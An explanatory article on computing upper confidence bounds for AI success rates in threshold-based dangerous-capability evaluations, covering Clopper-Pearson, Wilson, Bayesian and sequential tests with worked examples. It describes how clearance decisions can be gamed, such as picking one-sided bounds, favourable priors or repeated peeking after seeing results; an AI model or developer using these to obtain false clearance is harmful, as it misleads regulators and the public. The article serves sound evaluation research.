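# Upper confidence bounds on AI capability in threshold-based safety evaluations

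## What a threshold evaluation decides, and why a low score is not enough

An upper confidence bound on AI capability is a statistical ceiling, calculated from test results, on how often a model succeeds at a task. Its main use is in safety testing, where a developer needs to show that a new model lacks some dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or has it only below an agreed level. A low test score is not enough to show this, because a capable model can score low on a short test by chance, or because the testers did not draw the skill out well. No statistical formula can correct for the second problem, but the bound accounts for chance by replacing "the model scored 3%" with "the model's success rate is no higher than 15%", using a method with a known error rate.

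### Thresholds and what they trigger

A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or restrictions. The large AI companies include such thresholds in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has levels named High and Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) paraphrases the Critical level for cybersecurity as one a model can reach by independently discovering unknown vulnerabilities and developing attacks on hardened real-world systems. When OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at that level in September 2026, it planned to release the model but initially limit access to its advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

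Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a similar arrangement. Under the version of its policy in force in 2025, a model that reached certain thresholds needed the "ASL-3" protections, which combined stricter security around the trained model with stricter blocking of weapons-related requests. Anthropic explained when it released Claude Opus 4 that the same requirement applied if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. So under such a policy, a developer that wants to keep its ordinary safeguards has to show that its model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

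Most thresholds are stated in words, and no one can safely test the harms they describe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators instead measure performance on proxy tasks, such as helping a person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, and use the results to infer where the model stands relative to the threshold. A company may need several sets of tasks for one kind of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

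### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

Suppose the proxy task is to break into a practice server. If the model gets in once, and the testers have checked that it did so without help, then it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability, because the model can do at least this much. If the model fails ten times, it might still get in on the eleventh attempt. Each additional failure lowers the upper confidence bound on the model's success rate, but no number of failures brings that bound to zero.

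A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and developers routinely rely on such tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls the reasoning an inability argument, which uses poor results on proxy tasks as evidence that a system is incapable of some harmful act even without safeguards. OpenAI argued this way when it judged its GPT-5.6 models to be below the Critical cyber level. Two of the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but they could not carry out autonomous attacks in testing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the step from "we could not make it do this" to "it is safe to deploy" often goes unstated, and argues that regulators should make developers defend it.

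In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart go further and deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds on capability at all, since better prompts, tools or further training might make a model succeed where it failed before. An upper confidence bound makes a narrower claim than the one they reject. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when an evaluator may conclude, from the number of successes in a number of independent attempts, that the success rate is below a stated threshold. That question has an exact answer, but the answer holds only for the model as tested, with those prompts and tools. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies to anyone who treats it as a bound on the model's full potential.

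### A 10% threshold

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Changing the seed can change the result, so evaluators repeat the task. A trial is an attempt that they count as a separate piece of evidence. The success rate is the probability that the model succeeds on one trial under the stated test procedure. Evaluators cannot observe this rate directly, so they estimate it with the score, which is the share of trials that succeeded. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes most dangerous-capability evaluations similarly, as running each task and translating the result into a probability that the model can solve it.

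Suppose that a safety policy sets the threshold at a success rate of 10%. The model attempts the task 30 times and succeeds once. Its score is 3.3%, a third of the threshold, but its true success rate could still be above 10%.

However, a model with a true success rate of exactly 10%, the threshold, would often do just as badly. It would average three successes in 30 trials, but in about 18% of such tests it would succeed once or not at all. One success is therefore weak evidence that the model being tested is below the threshold. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for 1 success in 30 trials is about 14.9%, the true rate at which a result this low would occur only 5% of the time. Because this bound is above 10%, the evaluator cannot clear the model.

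With 1 success in 60 trials, the upper bound falls to about 7.7%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the evaluator can clear the model. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have one success or none in only about 1.4% of such tests.

Between those examples, the number of trials rose and the score fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. If the score had stayed at 3.3%, with 2 successes in 60 trials, the bound would have been about 10.1% and the model would have narrowly missed clearance. More trials help, but they do not guarantee clearance.

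The 95% figure describes the method, not this particular model. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and calculated a new bound each time, the bound would fall below the true success rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. To say there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is under 14.9%, evaluators would also need to assume how likely various success rates were before the test.

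Medical trials face the same problem. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes two hypothetical trials of one drug, both of which estimate that it lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 18%. With 500 patients, the confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from a large benefit to an 18% increase in risk, and the guide calls the trial inconclusive. With 4,500 patients, the interval includes only benefits.

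### Three outcomes and two ways to be wrong

The same data give a one-sided lower bound, a value that exceeds the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. If the upper bound is below the threshold, the evaluator clears the model. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the test has shown that the model is above it. Otherwise, the threshold lies between the bounds and the result is inconclusive.

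For a 10% threshold, with each bound at 95% confidence, the outcomes fall as follows.

| Trials | Successes that clear the model | Inconclusive | Successes that show it to be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none possible | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
| 30 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 60 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 10 | 11 or more |

When the threshold is a rate, it is harder to prove either that a model is above it or that it is below it. One success proves that the model can do the task, but the right-hand column shows that it takes seven in 30 to prove that the model does it more than 10% of the time.

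Evaluators can write such a rule before they see any results. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) did this for a different rate, how often an acceptance gate let a wrong answer through. Its rule, sealed in advance, used the upper and lower 95% bounds on that rate and allowed three outcomes.

Company announcements loosely match the three outcomes, since companies rely on expert judgement as well as scores. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a clearance on cyber capabilities, judging it to be below the Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", which corresponds to an inconclusive result, and in September it judged that Astra had reached the Critical level. Models in the same release can also fall on different sides of a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the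 High level for AI self-improvement but Sol does not.

Clearances get harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessment than it would like. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thinks confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. One reason is that if the threshold is a 10% success rate, an upper confidence bound has plenty of room to fall below it when the model's true rate is 1%, but very little when the true rate is 8%.

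An evaluator who follows the rule can make two mistakes. A false clearance is clearing a model whose true rate is at or above the threshold. A false alarm is failing to clear a model whose true rate is below it, even if the result is only inconclusive. The 95% bound keeps false clearances to at most 5% of tests for any model at or above the threshold, but it doesn't limit false alarms. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail to get clearance in about 26% of 30-trial tests and about 12% of 60-trial tests.

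If the threshold marks a serious danger, it seems right for the guarantee to limit false clearance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, and that safety studies should therefore reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the case of a regulator who treats an unsafe deployment as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. Even then, the delay does some harm, and a rule that never cleared any model would avoid every false clearance but be useless.

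### "No evidence of danger" is a different standard

One way to set up the statistics is to assume that the model is below the threshold and look for data strong enough to overturn that assumption. If the data are too weak, which is more likely with a small test, the developer reports "no significant evidence of danger". A rule-out test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is at or above the threshold, and the developer clears the model only on significant evidence of safety, which a small test is less likely to provide.

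If a model succeeds in three of ten trials, its score is 30%, three times the 10% threshold. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would succeed three or more times in about 7% of such tests, which is above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The developer can therefore truthfully report no significant evidence that the model exceeds the threshold. A model with a true rate of 30% would pass by this standard about 65% of the time. The upper confidence bound for three successes in ten trials is about 61%.

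Ten failures in ten trials would not be enough for clearance, since the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be about 26%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the minimum at 29 trials without a success, which brings the bound below 10%. If the system is instead presumed safe, a developer benefits from testing less, because with only one trial even a success would not be statistically significant.

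When a study of whether AI helps people do harm finds no significant effect, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends running an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". This statistical test requires positive evidence that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. A rule-out test needs only the upper limit, because a model with too little hacking ability is not a safety concern.

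Whether a test counts as small depends on the threshold. Kaur considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If none of the 520 draws one, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, which rules out a rate of 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would also give no harmful answers 59% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that a model's rate is below 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found this problem in several widely cited evaluations, which reported that a capability was absent but had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

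## How the one-sided upper bound is computed

The bounds in the examples so far, such as 14.9% for 1 success in 30 trials, come from a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For each possible success rate, an evaluator calculates the probability that a model with that rate would score as low as the tested model or lower. The evaluator rules out every rate for which this probability is less than 5%, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the largest rate that remains. Because low scores become less likely as the true rate rises, the probability is exactly 5% at the bound.

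For x successes in n trials, the bound is therefore the value of p that solves

P(x or fewer successes in n trials, when each succeeds with probability p) = 0.05.

Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the true probability of each count of successes instead of an approximation. It assumes that every trial has the same success rate and that the trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the chance of success in another.

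### When the model never succeeds

The equation is easiest to solve when there are no successes. A model with success rate p fails one trial with probability 1 − p, and fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 trials, 0.05^(1/60) is about 0.951, so the bound is about 4.9%.

The "rule of three" approximates the upper bound without a calculator. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

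| Trials, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The shortcut is conservative, since it always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations with no complications, and recommended it when there are more than 30 cases. Kaur applies Hanley and Lippman-Hand's result to AI testing. The last row of the table matches one of her figures, since 299 is the fewest harmless responses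 that bring the bound below 1%.

### One success in 30, step by step

With one success in 30 trials, the evaluator adds two probabilities. The chance of no successes is (1 − p)^30. The chance of exactly one is 30 × p × (1 − p)^29, because the single success could come in any of the 30 trials. The evaluator then finds the value of p at which the two add up to 5%.

| True success rate | No successes | Exactly one | One or none |
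|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.24% | 14.13% | 18.37% |
| 12% | 2.16% | 8.84% | 11.00% |
| 14.86% | 0.80% | 4.20% | 5.00% |
| 17% | 0.37% | 2.30% | 2.67% |

The bound is 14.86%. No simple formula gives this number directly, but a computer can find it by trial and error or from the beta distribution, a standard probability curve. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the bound as a percentile of this distribution. For x successes in n trials, the bound is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which most spreadsheets can calculate.

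### Why one side is enough

Most statistical software reports a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% allowance for error, with 2.5% for a true rate below the lower end and 2.5% for a true rate above the upper end. An error at the lower end could not lead to a false clearance, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% at the upper end.

The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) state the general rule in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, by which the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval is a one-sided 95% bound. The software company GraphPad warns users in a note, *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, that a "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence when there are no successes.

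The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided bound can decide whether a model is cleared. If a model fails all 30 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 9.5%, below a 10% threshold, while the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 11.6%, above it. Both conventions are defensible, though the two-sided one is stricter. But a developer who can choose between them after seeing the result could easily pick the one that gives the answer it wants. Reports should therefore specify whether "95% confidence" is one-sided or two-sided.

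### What 95% confidence means

The method's guarantee follows from how it rules out rates. Suppose a model's true rate is 10%. The bound falls below 10% only if the model's score is so low that a model with a 10% rate would score that low or lower less than 5% of the time. So the chance that the bound falls below the true rate is less than 5%. The same reasoning works for every other true rate, so the evaluator does not need to know the rate in advance.

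The chance of error is often well below 5% because the number of successes must be a whole number. In the earlier 60-trial example, the risk of clearing a model with a true rate of 10% was only 1.4%. Allowing two successes instead of one would raise it to 5.3%, and no cutoff in between is possible. Garthwaite and colleagues plotted the true confidence of 97.5% upper bounds from 20 trials and found that it was commonly above 98.5% and sometimes above 99.5%.

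The share of passing models that are dangerous depends on which models are tested, and it can exceed 5%. Suppose that an agency gives 100 models 30 trials each and clears those that never succeed. If 50 of the models have a true rate of 10% and the other 50 have a rate of 1%, the agency can expect to clear about 2 of the first group and 37 of the second, so about one clearance in 20 is false. If 90 models have the 10% rate and only 10 have the 1% rate, it can expect to clear about 4 and 7, so about a third of its clearances are false, even though the test is just as reliable as before.

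The model's true success rate could be anywhere below the upper bound, including zero, so the bound is not an estimate of that rate. After 60 failures in 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%, but a model with a success rate of 1% would also fail all 60 trials about 55% of the time.

### Other ways to calculate the bound

Several other commonly used formulas can give quite different bounds when successes are rare. This is how they compare for a model that fails all 60 trials.

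| Method | 95% upper bound | What it assumes beyond independent trials with one success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | Scores follow a bell curve whose width the observed score can reveal |
| Wilson | 4.3% | Scores follow a bell curve whose width depends on the true rate |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.8% | Before the test, every success rate was equally likely |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4.9% | Nothing further |

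The normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, is the method in most introductory textbooks. For a one-sided 95% bound, it adds a margin of 1.645 × √(score × (1 − score)/n) to the score. When the score is zero, the margin is also zero, so a single failed attempt would give an upper bound of 0% and be enough to clear the model against any threshold.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show the interval shrinking to zero width on a real 20-question test of AI tool use. The interval can also be badly wrong with hundreds of trials. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often a two-sided 95% interval would contain a true rate of 0.5%. It would do so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

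The Wilson method, from 1927, also uses a bell curve, but calculates the curve's width separately for each possible true rate instead of from the score. With no successes in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.71/(n + 2.71), or 4.3% for 60 trials. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for the success rates of AI agents that operate computers, because they avoid the zero-width problem. Brown and colleagues also recommend them for small samples, along with a Bayesian alternative.

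These recommendations are for two-sided intervals. Thulin excludes Wilson from his comparison of one-sided bounds because of its "very poor performance". Wilson performs poorly partly because it uses a symmetric bell curve to approximate a distribution that is lopsided when successes are rare. A two-sided interval can be too generous at one end and too strict at the other and still be right about 95% of the time, because the two errors offset each other, but a one-sided bound has no second end to offset its error.

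A 25-trial test with a 10% threshold shows how this can cause a false clearance. If the model fails every trial, the Wilson bound is 9.8% and the evaluator clears it. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would fail all 25 trials about 7.2% of the time, which is more than the 5% risk a 95% bound is meant to allow. The Clopper-Pearson bound for the same result is 11.3%, so an evaluator using it would not clear the model. The Wilson bound can also be the stricter of the two. With 0 successes in 60 trials at 97.5% confidence, it is very slightly higher than the Clopper-Pearson bound.

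Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative and prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They tested the methods on simulated benchmarks with true success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which is reasonable for someone who wants error bars that are right on average. In a rule-out test, however, the rates that matter are usually near 0%, and a bound that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Thulin notes that supporters of approximate methods sometimes dismiss the methods' worst failures because these tend to occur near 0% and 100%, where the researcher may have no interest in the answer. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) favors Wilson for most practical work but calls Clopper-Pearson the correct choice when it is essential to be conservative.

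That caution raises the bound only modestly. Thulin calculates that the exact bound is on average about 1/(2n) higher than the better approximate one-sided bounds, or about 0.8 percentage points with 60 trials. This difference could still prevent a developer from getting clearance if the result is close to the threshold.

### How much a Bayesian bound depends on the prior

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, which describes how likely each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Unlike a confidence bound, the updated probabilities support claims such as "there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 4.8%", but such a claim is unreliable if the prior is poorly chosen.

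With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the Bayesian bound here is close to the Clopper-Pearson bound. It exactly equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for one more failed trial, so 60 failures count as 61. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming as little as possible, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After 60 failures, it puts the bound at only 3.1%.

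Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this gap can become much wider. They considered a family of priors that treat success and failure symmetrically, including the uniform and Jeffreys priors. With ten failures in ten trials, the 95% bound could be as high as 23.8% or arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the prior. A few successes would rule out the priors' more extreme implications, but without any, the data cannot correct a prior that puts nearly all its weight close to zero.

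Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should stop looking for a neutral prior and use what they know. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. However, the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst might reasonably expect the new one to be similar. A prior that reflects this lowers the bound to 0.11% with the same data.

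They also argue that a deliberately high bound can be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while an estimate that used expert knowledge of the test gave 5.3%. The high bound made the positive result seem more likely to be a mistake, so the danger looked smaller.

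That problem doesn't arise in a clearance decision, where a higher success rate is always more worrying. The argument for using prior knowledge is harder to dismiss, since evaluators usually know something about a model before they test it, such as how its predecessor scored. But developers build new models to be more capable than the old ones, so an old score may not predict the new model's score well. It also matters who chooses the prior. If a developer starts from a uniform prior and adds background knowledge it considers equivalent to 28 failed trials, the 95% bound is already 9.8%, and the model passes a 10% threshold before anyone has tested it. If a developer uses a Bayesian bound for clearance, a reader needs to see the prior, and preferably the bound under a less favourable one.

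### Very rare outputs

All of these methods require a very large number of trials when the event of concern is extremely rare. By the rule of three, showing that a model produces some harmful output less than once in a million attempts would take about three million trials with no occurrences.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, examine this problem for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They start from Clopper-Pearson intervals and note that if the harmful answer is rare, sampling will usually not produce it, so the lower end of the interval stays at zero unless the number of samples is enormous. Both ends are also correct only at the chosen level of confidence, so the true probability can always lie outside them. They also point out that the interval does not narrow steadily as samples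 accumulate, since it jumps each time a harmful answer appears.

The alternative method uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer. The method searches for harmful answers instead of drawing answers at random. It uses patterns in the model's internal activity to pick out beginnings that seem likely to lead to harmful answers, extends those first, and adds up the probabilities of all the harmful answers it finds. This total is certain to be a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it. The certainty depends on defining harm by the same classifier used to label the answers.

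In one experiment with the small model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, random sampling found no harmful answers and gave a two-sided 95% interval from 0% to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful answer. With the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. The search did worse when harmful answers were common. In another experiment, 8.6% of the sampled answers were harmful, and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound was 2.4%, while the search gave a lower bound of only about 4 in a billion.

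The new method doesn't replace the Clopper-Pearson upper bound when clearing a model. It can prove that a harmful answer is possible, and even supply one, but it cannot show that such answers are rare, because a search that finds nothing may have missed them. In the first experiment the upper bound was still 5.2%, and only collecting more samples could lower it.

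## How many trials a clearance needs

Before running a rule-out test, an evaluator has to choose how many trials to run and how many successes to allow. Factory inspectors make the same choice when they check a sample of parts to decide whether to accept a shipment. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspection, calls the chance of accepting a bad shipment the customer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In a rule-out test, these correspond to the chances of a false clearance and a false alarm. Inspectors conventionally allow 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the customer's, but a dangerous capability would call for the stricter limit on false clearances.

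For a 10% threshold at 95% confidence, the smallest test that can clear a model has 29 trials and allows no successes. Allowing one success takes 46 trials, and allowing two takes 61. The last four columns give the chance that each test clears a model, depending on the model's true success rate.

| Trials | Successes allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
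| 29 | 0 | 75% | 56% | 23% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 92% | 77% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 61 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 41% | 4.9% |
| 76 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 47% | 4.7% |
| 89 | 4 | 99.8% | 97% | 54% | 5.0% |

All five tests pass a model at the threshold about equally often, but their pass rates for safer models differ widely. A model with a true rate of 2% passes the shortest test 56% of the time and the longest 97% of the time. These percentages are the tests' statistical power, the chance of clearing a model whose true rate is below the threshold.

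### Why allowing no successes causes false alarms

A model with a 2% success rate averages 0.58 successes in 29 trials. Because a single success is enough to deny clearance, the model fails the test 44% of the time. To pass the 29-trial test 95% of the time, a model would need a true success rate below about 0.18%, less than a fiftieth of the threshold.

Running more trials makes false alarms more common if the evaluator still allows no successes. With 60 trials and no successes allowed, the 2% model would pass only 30% of the time. The risk of clearing a model at the threshold would fall to about 0.2%, far below the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept. To reduce false alarms, the evaluator has to raise both the number of trials and the number of allowed successes.

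A test that allows no successes is still a sensible choice when trials are expensive and the evaluator expects none. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) used one to check an AI evaluation procedure for false positives. It found none in 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false positive rate, below the preset tolerance of 20%. Fourteen components would have been enough to meet that tolerance, but a tolerance of 10% would have required more than 20.

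### The gap between safe and unsafe

To be fairly sure of clearing a model, an evaluator also needs more trials the closer the model's true rate is to the threshold. With a 10% threshold and both error rates limited to 5%, a model with a true rate of 1% needs 61 trials, and one with a true rate of 2% needs 89. A true rate of 5% requires about 300 trials, and 8% requires about 2,200. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a similar example from manufacturing, where 5% is an acceptable share of defective parts. Rejecting shipments with 15% defective parts takes a sample of 51, while rejecting shipments with 8% takes a sample of 226.

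An evaluator therefore has to guess the model's true rate when planning the test. The predecessor's score can inform this guess, and a bad guess matters less than it would in a Bayesian prior. If the new model is more capable than expected, the test probably won't clear it, but the limit on false clearances still holds.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95% power for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, where high power protects the public from a missed danger. In a rule-out test, the 5% limit on false clearances already provides that protection, and high power mainly protects the developer from an unnecessary restriction. A developer could reasonably save money by accepting less power, provided it accepts the result rather than rerunning the test until it passes.

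The extra trials may not cost much for a single task. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of one complex run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) at $5 to $15 for the most advanced models. At those prices, 89 trials cost $445 to $1,335. But a suite of 50 tasks with 100 trials each costs $25,000 to $75,000, and tests with human participants can cost far more per trial.

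### Stopping early

A test with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them when the answer is clear early. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester decides after each trial whether to stop. He gave the method its classic form in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester fixes two success rates in advance, one unsafe and one comfortably safe, and calculates how much more likely the results are under one than under the other.

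With rates of 10% and 2%, a failed trial is slightly more likely from the safer model, by a ratio of 98 to 90. A success is five times as likely from the more dangerous one. The evaluator keeps a running total of the logarithms of these ratios:

- each failure adds ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.085;
- each success adds ln(0.02/0.10) = −1.609.

If both error rates are 5%, the boundaries are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.944. The evaluator clears the model when the total reaches the upper boundary, stops without clearing it when the total reaches the lower one, and otherwise runs another trial. One success offsets about 19 failures, so the rule fits in a short table.

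| Successes so far | Clear the model at trial | Stop without clearance if they all came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 75 | the first 5 trials |
| 3 | 95 | the first 25 trials |
| 4 | 115 | the first 45 trials |

The model is cleared after 35 straight failures. If it succeeds twice in the first five trials, the evaluator stops the test because clearance has become unlikely. Under the three-outcome rule, that result is inconclusive, since the one-sided 95% lower bound for 2 successes in 5 trials is only 7.6%, too low to prove that the model is above the threshold.

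Wald's boundaries are approximate because the total usually jumps past them instead of landing on them. The approximation is harmless in this example, where a model with a true rate of 10% is cleared about 4.9% of the time and a model at 2% fails to be cleared about 3% of the time. The 2% model needs about 55 trials on average, nearly 40% fewer than the 89 in the fixed test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar figure in the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper. They claim that when the capability is absent, their version of Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. The saving depends on the rates and on the fixed test used for comparison. If the model can never do the task, for instance, Wald's test always takes 35 trials here, six more than the 29-trial test that allows no successes. The extra six trials give the evaluator a much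 lower risk of a false alarm if the model succeeds occasionally.

Bhardwaj applies the method to a different problem, checking whether a software agent has become less reliable after an update, and reports that it cut the number of trials by 78% in his experiments. His worked example gives an average of 34 trials for an agent whose success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, but his formula gives about 54.

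The test takes longest when a model's true rate lies between the two rates. If it is near 5%, the total drifts neither up nor down, and the test takes nearly 80 trials on average and sometimes many more. Evaluators therefore need to set a maximum number of trials in advance and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

Evaluators also need to choose the two rates carefully. In ordinary quality control, inspectors often put one rate on each side of the cutoff and accept either result for borderline cases. For driver-assistance systems, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) requires both rates to be more conservative than the acceptable threshold. Putting the higher rate exactly at the threshold, as in the example, is the loosest choice that still limits false clearances to about 5%. If the evaluator used 5% and 15% instead, a model with a true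 rate of 10% would be cleared about four times in ten.

A sequential test saves trials but may not save time, because it has to wait for each result, while an evaluator can run all 89 trials of a fixed test at once. Checking after every batch of trials is a compromise. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a two-stage version in which inspectors take a second sample of 88 parts only if the first 88 are inconclusive. If 1% of the parts are defective, this takes about 106 parts on average, compared with 134 for a single sample with similar risks. According to the chapter, even this is impractical when each round of testing takes days.

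### Checking the bound after every trial

The ordinary upper bound loses its guarantee if an evaluator recalculates it after each trial and stops as soon as it falls below the threshold, rather than using Wald's method. With a 10% threshold, the evaluator would clear a model after 29 trials with no successes. If there had been one success, they would continue to 46 trials, if there had been two, to 61, and so on. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would have a new chance to pass each time, and by the 89th trial its total chance of being cleared would be about 11%, more than twice the permitted risk.

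"Anytime-valid" statistical methods stay reliable however often someone looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, explains them with a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the model succeeds 10% of the time. The gambler starts with $1. Each failed trial multiplies the money by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089, and each success cuts it to a fifth. If the true rate is 10%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average.

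A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator can therefore clear the model when the gambler's money reaches $20, and the risk of false clearance is at most 5% no matter when or why the evaluator stops testing. This is Wald's running total with the upper boundary raised from ln 19 to ln 20, so clearance takes 36 straight failures instead of 35.

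*agent-risk* (2026) uses a boundary of this kind to certify AI agents after a change. It shows that the limit on false certification holds even when the probability of harm varies between trials, as long as each trial's probability, given everything that happened before it, is at or above the threshold.

Some anytime-valid methods need far more data. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps sampling a model's answers until a bound on the error rate falls below a limit or rises above it. After n samples, the margin around the observed rate is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/0.05)/(2n)) at 95% confidence. With no errors, this margin first falls below 10% at the 296th sample. The method needs this many samples because the margin is as wide for an observed rate of 0% as for one of 50%, although results vary much less when the true rate is close to zero.

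### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and each test has a 5% risk of a false clearance. If ten capabilities were all exactly at their thresholds and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false clearance would be up to 40%. Whether the developer should correct for this depends on what it wants to claim.

A developer needs a correction if it publishes ten upper bounds and wants to be 95% confident that all ten are correct. It also needs one if it makes a separate decision on each capability, such as removing the safeguards for hacking but keeping those for biology, and wants at most a 5% chance of any wrong clearance. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, and the shortest test that can clear a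 10% threshold grows from 29 trials to 51. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and another named after the statistician R. J. Simes.

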